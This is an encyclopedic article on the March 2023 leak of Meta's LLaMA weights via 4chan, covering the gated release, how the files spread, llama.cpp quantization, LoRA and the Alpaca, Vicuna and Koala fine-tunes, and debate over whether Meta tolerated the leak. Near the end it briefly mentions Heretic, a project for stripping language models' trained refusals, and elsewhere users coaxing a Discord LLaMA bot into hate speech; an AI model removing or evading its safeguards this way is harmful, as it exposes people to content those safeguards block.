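# The March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights and its part in the open-model boom

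## How LLaMA was released and how its weights leaked

LLaMA is a family of large language models that Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced on 24 February 2023. Meta offered the models to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted the model files as a torrent, which let anyone download them from other users instead of a central server. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

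The better known of two major claims about the leak is that it started the boom in language models that anyone can download and modify. *Open-Source LLMs*, an essay on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, says researchers and programmers began modifying the model "immediately" after it got out. The most quoted version of the claim comes from a Google employee's memo, published in May 2023. The other claim is that Meta wanted the leak, or at least let it happen. People suspected this soon after the leak. When Slashdot, a technology forum, reposted the Vice story under the same title, a reader asked "Leak or PR stunt?" and pointed out that a link to the torrent had been on Meta's own code page for days.

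Both claims are hard to judge without distinguishing three events: Meta's release of LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, the unauthorised leak in March, and Meta's decision that July to let the general public download a successor, Llama 2.

### Weights, and what "open" means

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, using an enormous amount of text, until the model predicts the next word well. The code that runs a model is short by comparison, and releasing it gives away little. Anyone who also has the weights can run and change the model without its maker's permission, and avoids most of the cost of training one. According to a May 2023 New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, such training usually required hundreds of specialised chips and tens of millions of dollars.

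LLaMA was a base model, which Meta had trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who later helped distribute the leaked files, explained in an interview transcript posted under his username, shawwn (2023), that there was no point in asking LLaMA what the theory of relativity is. The user had to type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish the sentence. ChatGPT also began as a base model, and OpenAI then trained it further. Stanford's Alpaca, released less than two weeks after the leak, was LLaMA with a cheap version of that further training.

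An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Open source is a stricter standard that requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a model, so a licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify. Few people observed this distinction in 2023. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* called LLaMA an "open-source package" that people could request access to, though in February 2023 it was neither open source nor open-weight. The difference still matters to developers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, welcomed Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 2026 model under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, as a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old".

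### Four models, built to be cheap to run

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the research paper behind the release, explains why these files were worth stealing. It starts from a 2022 result by Hoffmann and colleagues, who had worked out how best to split a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more text. For a model of 10 billion parameters, they recommended about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 tokens per parameter.

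Touvron and colleagues objected that the recipe minimises the cost of training, which a developer pays once, and not the cost of running the model, which the developer pays every time somebody uses it. A small model trained for much longer than the recipe calls for may cost more to train than a larger one of the same quality, but it will be cheaper in the end. They found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

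The paper gives the parameter and token counts below; the last two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Size at two bytes per parameter (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 149 | 13.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 77 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 | 1.4 | 43 | 65.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 21 | 130.4 |
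| All four | 117.4 | | | 234.8 |

So the largest model stayed close to the earlier recipe, and the smallest went more than seven times past it. (The 33B model often appears as "30B", including in the leaked files.)

The result that drew the most attention was that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on most benchmarks. The paper gives scores for both models on seven common-sense tests, and LLaMA-13B leads on five. Some of the leads are tiny, such as 79.2 to 78.9 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA-13B leads by 78.1 to 60.5. GPT-3 is slightly ahead on the other two tests. The 65B model was roughly level with the best models that DeepMind and Google had described, though it was a few points behind them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

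These results are from early 2023, and newer models overtook them long ago. At the time, OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 only through its own servers, while LLaMA-13B could run on a single GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs these models. But no hobbyist could have paid to train the 65B model, which took about 21 days on 2,048 high-end GPUs, or roughly a million GPU-hours.

Downloadable language models existed before LLaMA. The LLaMA paper lists several, including OPT, GPT-NeoX and BLOOM, but says none of them is competitive with Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM. This is consistent with the assessment in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the leak made LLaMA the most powerful model available to the public.

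### Release by application

Meta opened its announcement of 24 February, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), by saying that it was "publicly releasing" the models. This was true only of the code, which Meta put on GitHub, a software-sharing site, under the GPLv3, a standard open-source licence. Further down the same page, Meta said it would grant access to the weights case by case to academic researchers, to people at organisations in government, civil society and academia, and to industrial research laboratories. Meta's *LLaMA Model Card*, the data sheet that accompanied the models, gives the licence as a "Non-commercial bespoke license".

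Meta chose a gated release for LLaMA, in which the developer shares the weights themselves, but only with applicants it has approved. Applicants filled in a Google form, and Meta reviewed their applications and sent a download link to those it approved.

According to The New York Times (2023), Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company and soon had more than 100,000 requests. Once approved researchers had the files, only the licence barred them from sharing them. *BloombergGPT* (2023), a March 2023 paper about a language model for finance, cites LLaMA as an example of release by application and warns that "selective access to researchers" does not guarantee that weights won't leak. Bloomberg's researchers kept their own model's weights private, partly because people can extract training text from weights and they had trained the model on company data.

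### The leak

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the most detailed report of the first post. A user named "llamanon" posted the torrent on 4chan's technology board, in the AI Chatbot General thread, where people test new chatbots' role-playing abilities. News of the leak then spread to Twitter and GitHub. 80 Level, a site for game developers, credits Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, with noticing it first.

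Someone also opened a pull request on Meta's own GitHub page. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's files, which anyone can submit and which stays visible even if the owners don't accept it. This one proposed to "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", and it put the torrent link beside the Google form that applicants were supposed to fill in. 80 Level attributes the joke to the leaker, but Analytics India Magazine does not say who made it.

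Presser was downloading the files by torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the parts that had already arrived and found a working web link in a script. It was the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had evidently included it by mistake. The link let him download the models directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second, about twenty times the torrent speed he noted on 4 March. He was experimenting with the models within about half an hour, and he made his discovery public.

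Meta closed the link within two hours. By Presser's account it was then about two in the morning, on what must have been 4 or 5 March. He copied the whole set to R2, a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for outgoing data. Thousands of people downloading more than 200 gigabytes each would normally have left him with a ruinous bill. Ninety minutes later his download script was working again, from his own mirror. He assumed that thousands of people used it. He had no count of downloads, but his announcement had more than 140,000 views.

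After the leak, Meta could make the files harder to find, and tried to with takedown notices, but it could not get them back. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this is true of published weights in general: hosting sites can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but no one can recall the copies people have already stored.

Many early users were disappointed with the model. Presser had half expected it to be poor himself, until he tried changing the settings in Meta's sample code. The original settings did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself and made its choice of words too random. With his changes, he thought the output was close to GPT-3's, and he had published his improved version by 7 March.

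### The date and the contents

Sources disagree about the day of the first post. Analytics India Magazine puts it at around 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time, which is 16:15 UTC on 2 March. The Verge says 3 March, and CyberScoop says Friday, which is the same day. Time zones don't explain the difference, because at 16:15 UTC it was still Thursday everywhere in Europe and the Americas. More likely, American reporters dated the leak from the day it spread beyond 4chan, since the pull request on Meta's page is from 3 March. The weights were probably first posted on 2 March and circulated widely from 3 March, though only one outlet gives the earlier date.

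It is also unclear which models the first post contained. Analytics India Magazine mentions only the 7B and 65B versions, while *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, refers to "the entire package". There may have been more than one torrent, because a second pull request on Meta's page offered an alternative set of weights. It is just as possible that the magazine named the smallest and largest models as shorthand for the full range.

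It is much clearer what was circulating a day or two later, because the notes Presser published with his script show that people were downloading the complete set of four models. He recorded a total size of 235,164,838,073 bytes. The models have 117.4 billion parameters between them, which should take up 234.8 billion bytes at two bytes each, a common way of storing weights. The two figures differ by less than 0.2 per cent, which rounding in the published parameter counts and a few small accompanying files could easily explain.

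### Were the files genuine, and who leaked them?

Presser's notes also contain the best evidence that the files were real. After downloading the models from Meta's servers, he pointed a torrent program at his copy. A torrent carries a digital fingerprint for each piece of its contents, and the program shares a local file only if the fingerprints match. The program began sharing his copy at once, so the files from 4chan were identical to the ones Meta was sending to an approved applicant.

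The Verge got separate confirmation from Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer who compared the leaked version with the official one and reported that they matched. Meta would not discuss the leak's authenticity or origin with The Verge, saying only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which does not seem to be a denial.

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker, llamanon, had left a unique identifier in the model, a code that Meta had put there to catch leakers. Presser, who had used the leaked files, gave a more believable account, in which the identifier was the leaker's personal download link, in a script beside the weights. He did not think the leaker worked for Meta, because the link was of the kind that Meta sent to outside applicants. He thought Meta could find the person by checking the link against its list of approved applicants, and said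 he would be "shocked" if it didn't. Meta has not published the result of any such check. Press reports in March 2023 identified the leaker only as an anonymous 4chan user, and nine months later The New York Times still wrote "someone".

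## What people built on LLaMA in spring 2023, and whose copies they used

Even the smallest LLaMA model, at 13.4 GB, needed more memory than most home computers had available in 2023. On 10 March, about a week after the first torrent, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published *llama.cpp*, a free program that ran this model on a MacBook. He warned users that he had "hacked" it in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly" (Gerganov, 2023). Over the next five weeks, researchers and hobbyists turned LLaMA into at least seven chatbots, several of them for a few hundred dollars or less.

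### How llama.cpp made the model fit

Gerganov used quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Meta's files had 16 bits per weight, enough for 65,536 different values. He cut this to 4 bits, enough for only 16 values. Because that is so few, the program splits the weights into small groups and keeps a scale factor for each group. With a scale factor of 0.01, for example, it stores a weight of 0.0234 as the whole number 2 and reads it back as 0.02.

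In Gerganov's log from the first day, the model took up 4,017 MB, or about 5 bits for each of its 6.7 billion weights. At exactly 4 bits each, the weights would need 3.4 GB, but the scale factors take up space too. The program needed another 512 MB of working memory and produced about 18 tokens a second. The text usually got much worse after 30 or 40 tokens, and Gerganov did not yet know how much quantization affected its quality.

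Later measurements suggest that it did little harm. *Inference of LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, the llama.cpp manual as of about June 2023, compares versions of the model by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 6 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model | Bits per weight | File size (GB) | Perplexity |
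|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 13.0 | 5.91 |
| LLaMA-7B | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.16 |
| LLaMA-13B | 16 | 25.0 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-13B | 4.5 | 6.8 | 5.39 |

Quantization made the 7B model about 4 per cent worse on this measure and more than twice as fast. The quantized 13B model beat the full-precision 7B model while taking up about half the space. People short of memory therefore got better results from a large quantized model than from a small one at full precision.

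People soon tried LLaMA on much weaker machines. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison recorded a 4 GB Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, running the 7B model at ten seconds per token on 11 March. Someone ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token on 13 March, and an older Pixel 5 reached one second per token the next day. By early April, a PC with 32 GB of memory could comfortably run the 30B model, according to Justine (2023), a programmer's post about faster loading in llama.cpp.

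Most of the code in llama.cpp was older than LLaMA. Gerganov told The Changelog, a software podcast, that he had already written a library for the matrix arithmetic and was trying 4-bit quantization on a speech-recognition model. He then adapted his code for GPT-J, an earlier downloadable language model. He had posted a similar program for OpenAI's older GPT-2 in 2022, but hardly anyone was interested. LLaMA was a far better model than GPT-2, but Gerganov thought llama.cpp was probably popular because of the excitement about ChatGPT, which had come out between the two programs.

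### Alpaca and instruction tuning

As a base model, LLaMA did not reliably do what a user asked. AI companies dealt with this by fine-tuning their models on large numbers of requests and good answers, many of which they paid people to write. A Stanford group instead fine-tuned LLaMA on examples from an OpenAI model, and announced the resulting model, Alpaca, on 13 March.

To make *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 requests and answers that people had written for an earlier project. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model, and had it write 52,000 similar examples for less than $500. Training LLaMA-7B to produce the same answers then took three hours on eight A100s (Nvidia's data-centre GPUs) and cost less than $100.

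Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which model each came from. They preferred Alpaca's in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89. The test requests included tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, where a fluent answer is often good enough. Alpaca was less dependable on facts. It wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, and Taori and colleagues thought it hallucinated more often than text-davinci-003.

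### Fine-tuning on a gaming card

The Stanford group had adjusted all 6.7 billion weights. On 14 March a GitHub user called tloen published *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), code that did similar training in under five hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming GPU.

It used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them. Many of the weights in LLaMA-7B sit in square matrices of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries each. To correct such a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and adds their product:

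W′ = W + BA

The product BA is as big as W, but it depends on only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W contains. This limits the correction to a simple one, with a rank (the number of independent patterns it combines) of at most 8. Training needs extra memory for every number it adjusts, so the method saves memory by adjusting very few.

*LLaMA-Adapter* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.2 million trained parameters for Alpaca-LoRA, which matches two LoRA corrections in each of the model's 32 layers. These parameters fit in a 16.8 MB file, while the full Alpaca model takes up 13 GB. Tloen published no scores, only sample answers next to Alpaca's and a list of errors. For instance, both Alpaca-LoRA and Alpaca named Emmanuel Macron when asked about the king of France in 2019.

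Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, cut the number of trained parameters to 1.2 million with a method they first published in late March. They froze LLaMA-7B and put ten trainable vectors, each of 4,096 numbers, in front of the text in 30 of its layers. Random vectors would have disrupted the working model, so they multiplied the vectors' influence by a factor that started at zero and changed during training. Without the zero start, accuracy on a set of science questions, some with pictures, fell from 84 to 41 per cent, about what guessing would give. Training on Alpaca's 52,000 examples took one hour on eight A100s.

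### Chatbots built from conversations

Alpaca's examples were single requests, each with one answer. The next projects used data closer to real use: ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a website called ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which a team from Berkeley and four other universities announced on 30 March, describes fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 of these conversations. The team raised the maximum text length in training from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048. It put the training cost at about $300, which it kept down by renting spare cloud capacity that the provider could take back at any time.

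A second Berkeley group released Koala, also a 13B model, on 3 April. Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained it on about 30,000 ShareGPT conversations and several public datasets, including Alpaca's examples and people's ratings of chatbot answers. Training took six hours on eight A100s, which would typically cost less than $100 to rent for that long. To their surprise, a version trained only on ChatGPT's answers and conversations did slightly better than the one trained on all the data. They suggested that choosing data carefully might improve open models more than making them larger would.

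The company Nomic AI released GPT4All in late March. It used LoRA to train LLaMA-7B on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. GPT4All appealed to people mainly because they could download a 4-bit file and run it on an ordinary computer.

Open Assistant, a project of the German non-profit LAION, used example conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, rather than relying on OpenAI's models. The project did not start with LLaMA, as Taori and colleagues already mention it on 13 March as another open effort. Its April release included a version built on LLaMA-30B.

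### What the early tests could show

Every model in these tests is long out of date, but the results shaped what people believed about open models in 2023. The most famous result was Vicuna's "90%* ChatGPT Quality", where the asterisk led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

The Vicuna team had GPT-4 help write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and then grade pairs of answers out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92 per cent of ChatGPT's total. That is much less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55 per cent of the questions, and even the original LLaMA-13B, with no fine-tuning, got 513 out of a possible 800. The grades also depended on the opponent, since Vicuna got 704 points when paired with Alpaca. LMSYS said that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics. A later version of the LLaMA-Adapter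 paper used the same kind of test to claim more wins than losses against Alpaca, so that claim has the same weaknesses.

To evaluate Koala, about 100 crowd workers compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. On 180 real questions that users had posted online, they rated Koala at least equal to Alpaca in 70 per cent of cases, and at least equal to ChatGPT in more than half. Koala's developers left out programming questions because the raters could not reliably judge them, so the test missed an area where a weaker model might be easy to spot.

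In May, the whole Koala team and one new co-author published a much more sceptical study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the results with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70 per cent as equal or better. The fine-tuned models did much worse on tests with known right answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31 and the original LLaMA-13B scored 20, but fine-tuning on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations lowered LLaMA's score to 15. Scores on a broad knowledge exam and a programming test did not improve either.

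The raters seem to have responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13 per cent of the time, and the model with the most fine-tuning 81 per cent of the time. When ChatGPT answered a second time, it used a list again in 83 per cent of cases. The fine-tuned models also sounded authoritative in nearly all their answers, including wrong ones.

LLaMA's score may have dropped from 20 to 15 because the test counts only exact matches, which penalises chatty answers, rather than because the model had forgotten facts. When Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B on 6,000 short questions and answers like those in the test, its score rose to 27. They took this as evidence that copying one narrow skill is feasible. Some of the gain probably came from learning the expected format, since 6,000 examples can contain only a small share of the facts the test covers.

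Their main conclusion does not depend on this one test. More ChatGPT data brought little or no improvement, while a larger base model brought a lot. They argued that a model gets most of its ability from its original training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use what it already knows. If so, these projects were cheap because Meta had already paid for the original training, and nobody could build a comparable chatbot this way without a good base model.

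### Where the weights came from

| Project | What the makers published | What users also needed | How the makers got LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Code | LLaMA's weights | Gerganov applied to Meta; outcome unclear |
| Alpaca | Training data and code | LLaMA's weights and a training run | Not stated |
| Alpaca-LoRA | Code and a LoRA file | LLaMA's weights, which the code downloaded | Public copy on Hugging Face |
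| LLaMA-Adapter | Code and a small add-on file | LLaMA's weights | Not stated |
| GPT4All | A complete 4-bit model | No LLaMA weights | Unclear |
| Vicuna | Code and weight differences | LLaMA's weights | Not stated |
| Koala | Code and weight differences | LLaMA's weights | Not stated |
| Open Assistant | Weight differences | LLaMA's weights | Unclear |

Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and LLaMA-Adapter came from universities and research laboratories, so their developers probably had approved copies of LLaMA, though none of the announcements or papers confirms it. Stanford's Alpaca team acted as if it had one, banning commercial use of Alpaca partly because of LLaMA's licence and asking Meta for guidance before releasing any weights.

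Gerganov was vaguer when the hosts of The Changelog asked whether he had needed to accept Meta's terms. He replied "I submitted a form, but…" and everyone laughed. He said he had read the terms and thought he was not violating them because he was not distributing the model. His first instructions simply told users to "obtain the original LLaMA model weights". By June, llama.cpp's manual directed people to Meta and banned download links from the project's pages.

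Approved access was not limited to professional researchers. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned LLaMA-13B into a chatbot for the messaging service Discord, and users got it to produce hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately.

Alpaca-LoRA is the clearest case of a project that relied on an unauthorised copy. Its script downloaded LLaMA from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, apparently from an account called decapoda-research. The file list of an early version of *Alpaca-LoRA* shows that its developer, tloen, labelled a change to the script "decapoda" on 13 March, and GitHub's *alpaca lora*, someone else's modified version, downloads the model from that account. The uploader first posted that copy on 5 March, according to the history in a duplicate, Hugging Face's *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf* (2023), but did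 not say where the files came from. The timing points to the torrent, though an approved researcher could also have uploaded them. Tloen knew about the problem and put "Better disclaimers about why using LLaMA without permission is very bad!" on the project's to-do list.

Another public copy on Hugging Face had a notice saying it was only for people whom Meta had approved and who had lost their own files or had trouble converting them.

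GPT4All's users did not need a separate copy of LLaMA's weights. llama.cpp's manual listed only Nomic's file and two small supporting files, one of them LLaMA's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so Nomic's file contained a complete, modified LLaMA.

The academic groups could have built their chatbots without the leak. They could also have shown them to the public, since the Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala teams all ran free web demos. But people who wanted to run or modify the chatbots at home needed the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Koala 7b*, which repeats the Koala team's instructions, LLaMA's licence did not allow the team to release Koala's full weights, so it released the differences between those weights and LLaMA's. If a weight was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Koala, the file would contain 0.03. These numbers are useless until someone adds them to the original weights, so in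 principle only people with access to LLaMA's weights could run Koala themselves.

One person with a copy of LLaMA could do the addition for everybody. A Hugging Face user called TheBloke did this for Koala's 7B version. TheBloke's *koala 7B HF* lists the commands, which download the original weights from another public copy of LLaMA. *koala-7B-HF* (2023), a listing on a model-hosting service, dates the upload to 7 April, four days after the Berkeley group announced Koala. People could then download a complete version without applying to Meta.

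## Whether Meta intended or tolerated the leak

People who suspect Meta of being behind the leak can mean different things. Meta may have arranged it by getting somebody to post the files, or foreseen a leak and gone ahead anyway because it didn't much mind. It may have been careless and never thought hard about what thousands of strangers would do with the weights. Or it may have tried to keep them restricted and failed. These possibilities overlap a good deal, since a company can expect some leakage, take weak precautions and still be annoyed when its files appear on 4chan. Only an arranged leak is incompatible with a real attempt to prevent one.

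There is no public evidence that Meta arranged the leak, and the little that is known about the leaker makes that less likely. There is a much stronger case that Meta took a risk it should have recognised. It is harder to establish whether its executives recognised the risk and accepted it.

### The argument inside Meta before the release

Meta's previous attempt at an open release had gone badly. In November 2022 its research lab, FAIR, released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, with a public demo and weights that anyone could download. Goldman (2024) recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that the chatbot cited nonexistent research papers and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta shut it down after three days of criticism. Twelve days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up but became a worldwide success.

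When someone on Twitter asked why Meta had restricted LLaMA, Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, answered that its previous attempt to give everybody a language model, Galactica, had met with "vitriol".

The New York Times also described a dispute inside the company. Meta's researchers in Paris had a nearly finished model called Genesis and wanted to release it as open source. When they asked for permission, the legal and policy teams objected, according to five people familiar with the discussion. The teams reminded Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on its platforms after the 2016 election. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that an open-source approach could attract attention from regulators already pursuing Meta. LeCun disagreed. He had always argued that open release would bring in outside developers, who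 would improve Meta's technology far faster and help it catch up.

In late January 2023 Zuckerberg told executives that he was reorganising parts of the company around AI, and he wanted to get a project out fast. Genesis was available, so Meta renamed it LLaMA and released it to researchers who applied and were approved, with a ban on commercial use. That looks like a compromise between the Paris team, which wanted a release, and the lawyers, though the newspaper does not call it one.

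Some people at Meta had a motive to leak the weights, since they had wanted them to be public and had just lost the argument. But the company as a whole had reason to avoid a leak, which would have brought on the trouble Newstead had warned about only weeks earlier. The download link that Shawn Presser found among the leaked files also suggests that the leaker was outside Meta, because it was the kind Meta sent to outside applicants. An employee could have worked through a friend with an approved application, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

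Meta's lawyers had a further reason for caution, which emerged in Kadrey v. Meta, a copyright suit by the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other writers. LLaMA's training data included Books3, a collection of 196,640 books copied from a pirate site. Presser, who later mirrored the leaked weights, had assembled it. The plaintiffs' *First Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes chat messages from December 2020 in which a Meta researcher, Tim Dettmers, passed on the lawyers' advice to avoid Books3. Dettmers added that the lawyers had not made a final decision on the datasets, but that in many cases it already seemed clear that Meta could not use the data or could not publish models trained on it. Meta trained LLaMA on Books3 anyway, so someone had evidently accepted the legal risk, but that risk was still a reason not to want the model to spread widely.

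### How hard it was to get approved

The application process does not seem to have been strict. Soon after the leak, one successful applicant wrote online that the weights had arrived very quickly, even though they had entered "None" in the compulsory field for previous publications. This is a single anonymous report, but it is consistent with The New York Times's figure of 4,000 people approved by Meta.

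With that many recipients, a leak was likely even if nearly all of them were trustworthy. Suppose that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

or 98 per cent. If the recipients were ten times as reliable, with a one-in-ten-thousand chance each, it would still be about 33 per cent. Meta may have approved fewer than 4,000 people by the day of the leak, which would bring both figures down. But anyone at Meta who had done this sum would have seen that the plan depended on almost perfect behaviour by people the company barely knew.

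The best reply in Meta's defense is that it had released a model in a similar way before without a leak. In May 2022 it offered OPT-175B, the largest of an earlier family of language models, to researchers who applied for it, and that model had still not leaked when LLaMA did ten months later. From that experience, Meta could honestly have expected LLaMA to stay with its approved users.

OPT-175B was much less tempting to steal, though. At two bytes per weight it takes up 350 GB, so loading it requires at least five 80 GB data-centre GPUs. Hardly any hobbyist could have used a copy. Meta had designed LLaMA to run efficiently, and its smallest version was 26 times smaller than OPT-175B. ChatGPT had also since come out, and many more people now wanted their own language model. The OPT precedent makes it more believable that Meta did not expect a leak, but it is a weak defence against the charge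 of carelessness.

### Takedowns, and the copies that stayed up

After closing the leaker's download link, Meta filed takedown requests against sites that were posting the model, according to Goldman.

The text of one such request, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), is public. It is dated 20 March, about two and a half weeks after the first torrent. OpSec Online, a brand-protection company, sent it to GitHub on Meta's behalf. OpSec named only the page where Presser had published his download script, and asked GitHub to act against both the page and his account. The page offered a way to download the weights but did not host them, which OpSec covered by objecting to "facilitating the downloading" of Meta's property.

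GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, or project pages. That number reflects the popularity of Presser's script more than Meta's determination, because it comes mostly from GitHub's rules on copied pages. Other users had copied Presser's page hundreds of times. When a network of copies has more than a hundred pages, and the complainant alleges that all or most of them infringe in the same way, GitHub processes the notice against every page. OpSec made that allegation after reviewing what it called a "representative number" of the copies.

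Copies were easy to find elsewhere. Hugging Face had hosted the copy Alpaca-LoRA used, and TheBloke posted the complete version of Koala there more than two weeks after the GitHub notice. Another converted copy on the site, Neko-Institute-of-Science's *LLaMA-7B-HF*, linked to a torrent labelled 4 April 2023 that contained the models from 7B to 65B. The uploader described the torrent as a way to save Hugging Face's bandwidth.

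The takedown notices and the gaps in them are weak evidence of what Meta wanted in February. Meta would probably have sent some notices even if it had secretly welcomed the leak, if only to protect its legal position. If it hated the leak, it might well have stopped after a few weeks anyway, since further notices took effort, used up goodwill and could not recover the files. The surviving copies are better evidence that Meta tolerated the leak after it happened than before.

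More oddly, nothing seems to have happened to the leaker, whom Presser had expected Meta to trace. Goldman and The New York Times both cover the aftermath, but neither mentions a lawsuit over the leak or names a culprit. Meta may have dealt with the person privately, found that the name on the application was false, or decided that suing a researcher would look worse than the leak. Any of these is more likely than a secret arrangement, but Meta's silence has left room to suspect one.

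A legal notice from 2026 sometimes comes up in discussions of whether Meta intended or tolerated the leak. *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc.*, Techyon's summary of a Reddit post, reports that a firm representing Meta sent the notice to Heretic, a free-software project for removing language models' trained refusals. The project said it had then taken down its derivatives of Llama models. The notice is probably real, since the project announced it, but Techyon does not connect it with the leak. The notice suggests that Meta still enforces its rights over Llama, but it has no bearing on what Meta wanted in 2023.

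### The senators' letter and the court case

The strongest official criticism came from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In a letter to Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023, they put the word "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that, given how little protection there was, Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also remarked that LeCun had called open models key to Meta's commercial success, which hints at a motive. But they accused Meta of negligence and did not allege that it had planned anything.

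The senators argued in part that Meta appeared not to have made any meaningful risk assessment, because its paper and model card did not discuss the consequences of public release. The New York Times later reported that executives had argued furiously about such consequences, including the danger of giving powerful technology to people with bad intentions. Meta had therefore thought about misuse, but it is not known whether it had considered misuse following a leak, as opposed to an open release. The senators were right about the carelessness if nobody raised that possibility, but if the lawyers did and Zuckerberg went ahead, he knowingly accepted the risk.

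The senators first asked Meta how it had assessed, before the release, the chance that LLaMA would reach people it had not approved. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers instead. Hosting it there would have made a leak much harder, though the senators accepted that having the full model allows kinds of research that a closed service does not. They asked for answers by 15 June.

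If Meta did answer, it does not seem to have published the details. A month later, Kadrey, Silverman and Golden (2023) wrote in their original *Complaint* that Meta had not disclosed its criteria, the recipients, or "what role it had, if any, in the leak". The words "if any" leave open the possibility that Meta had a role without alleging it. In December, the enlarged group of authors repeated the point about criteria and recipients. Their lawyers had little need to pursue Meta's role in the leak, as the suit was about its use of books.

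The suit eventually made internal Meta emails public. Piracy Monitor's *Employee statements claim Meta used pirated material to train LLaMA AI* describes a set from 2023 that appeared in the case in February 2025, in which employees worried about using Meta's internet addresses to torrent pirated material. Those emails are about how Meta got its training data. No internal message about the leak of the weights appears to have surfaced from the case, though the case files are extensive and could still contain one.

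### What the executives said afterwards

Zuckerberg discussed the leak on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2023. Fridman suggested that Meta had probably anticipated it. Zuckerberg neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that Meta had shared the model with researchers. When the subject came up again, he said "by sharing it with so many researchers, it did leave the building".

He did not sound upset. He said it had been "really neat" to see people run LLaMA on their own computers, and that llama.cpp's improvements had let Meta run its own versions with far less computing power. He stressed the restriction on commercial use. Companies knew they had no licence to put LLaMA into products, he said, and reputable ones had respected that. On this view, the restrictions had mostly worked, because they kept LLaMA out of other companies' products while Meta decided what to do next, even though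 they were never likely to keep the files from hobbyists.

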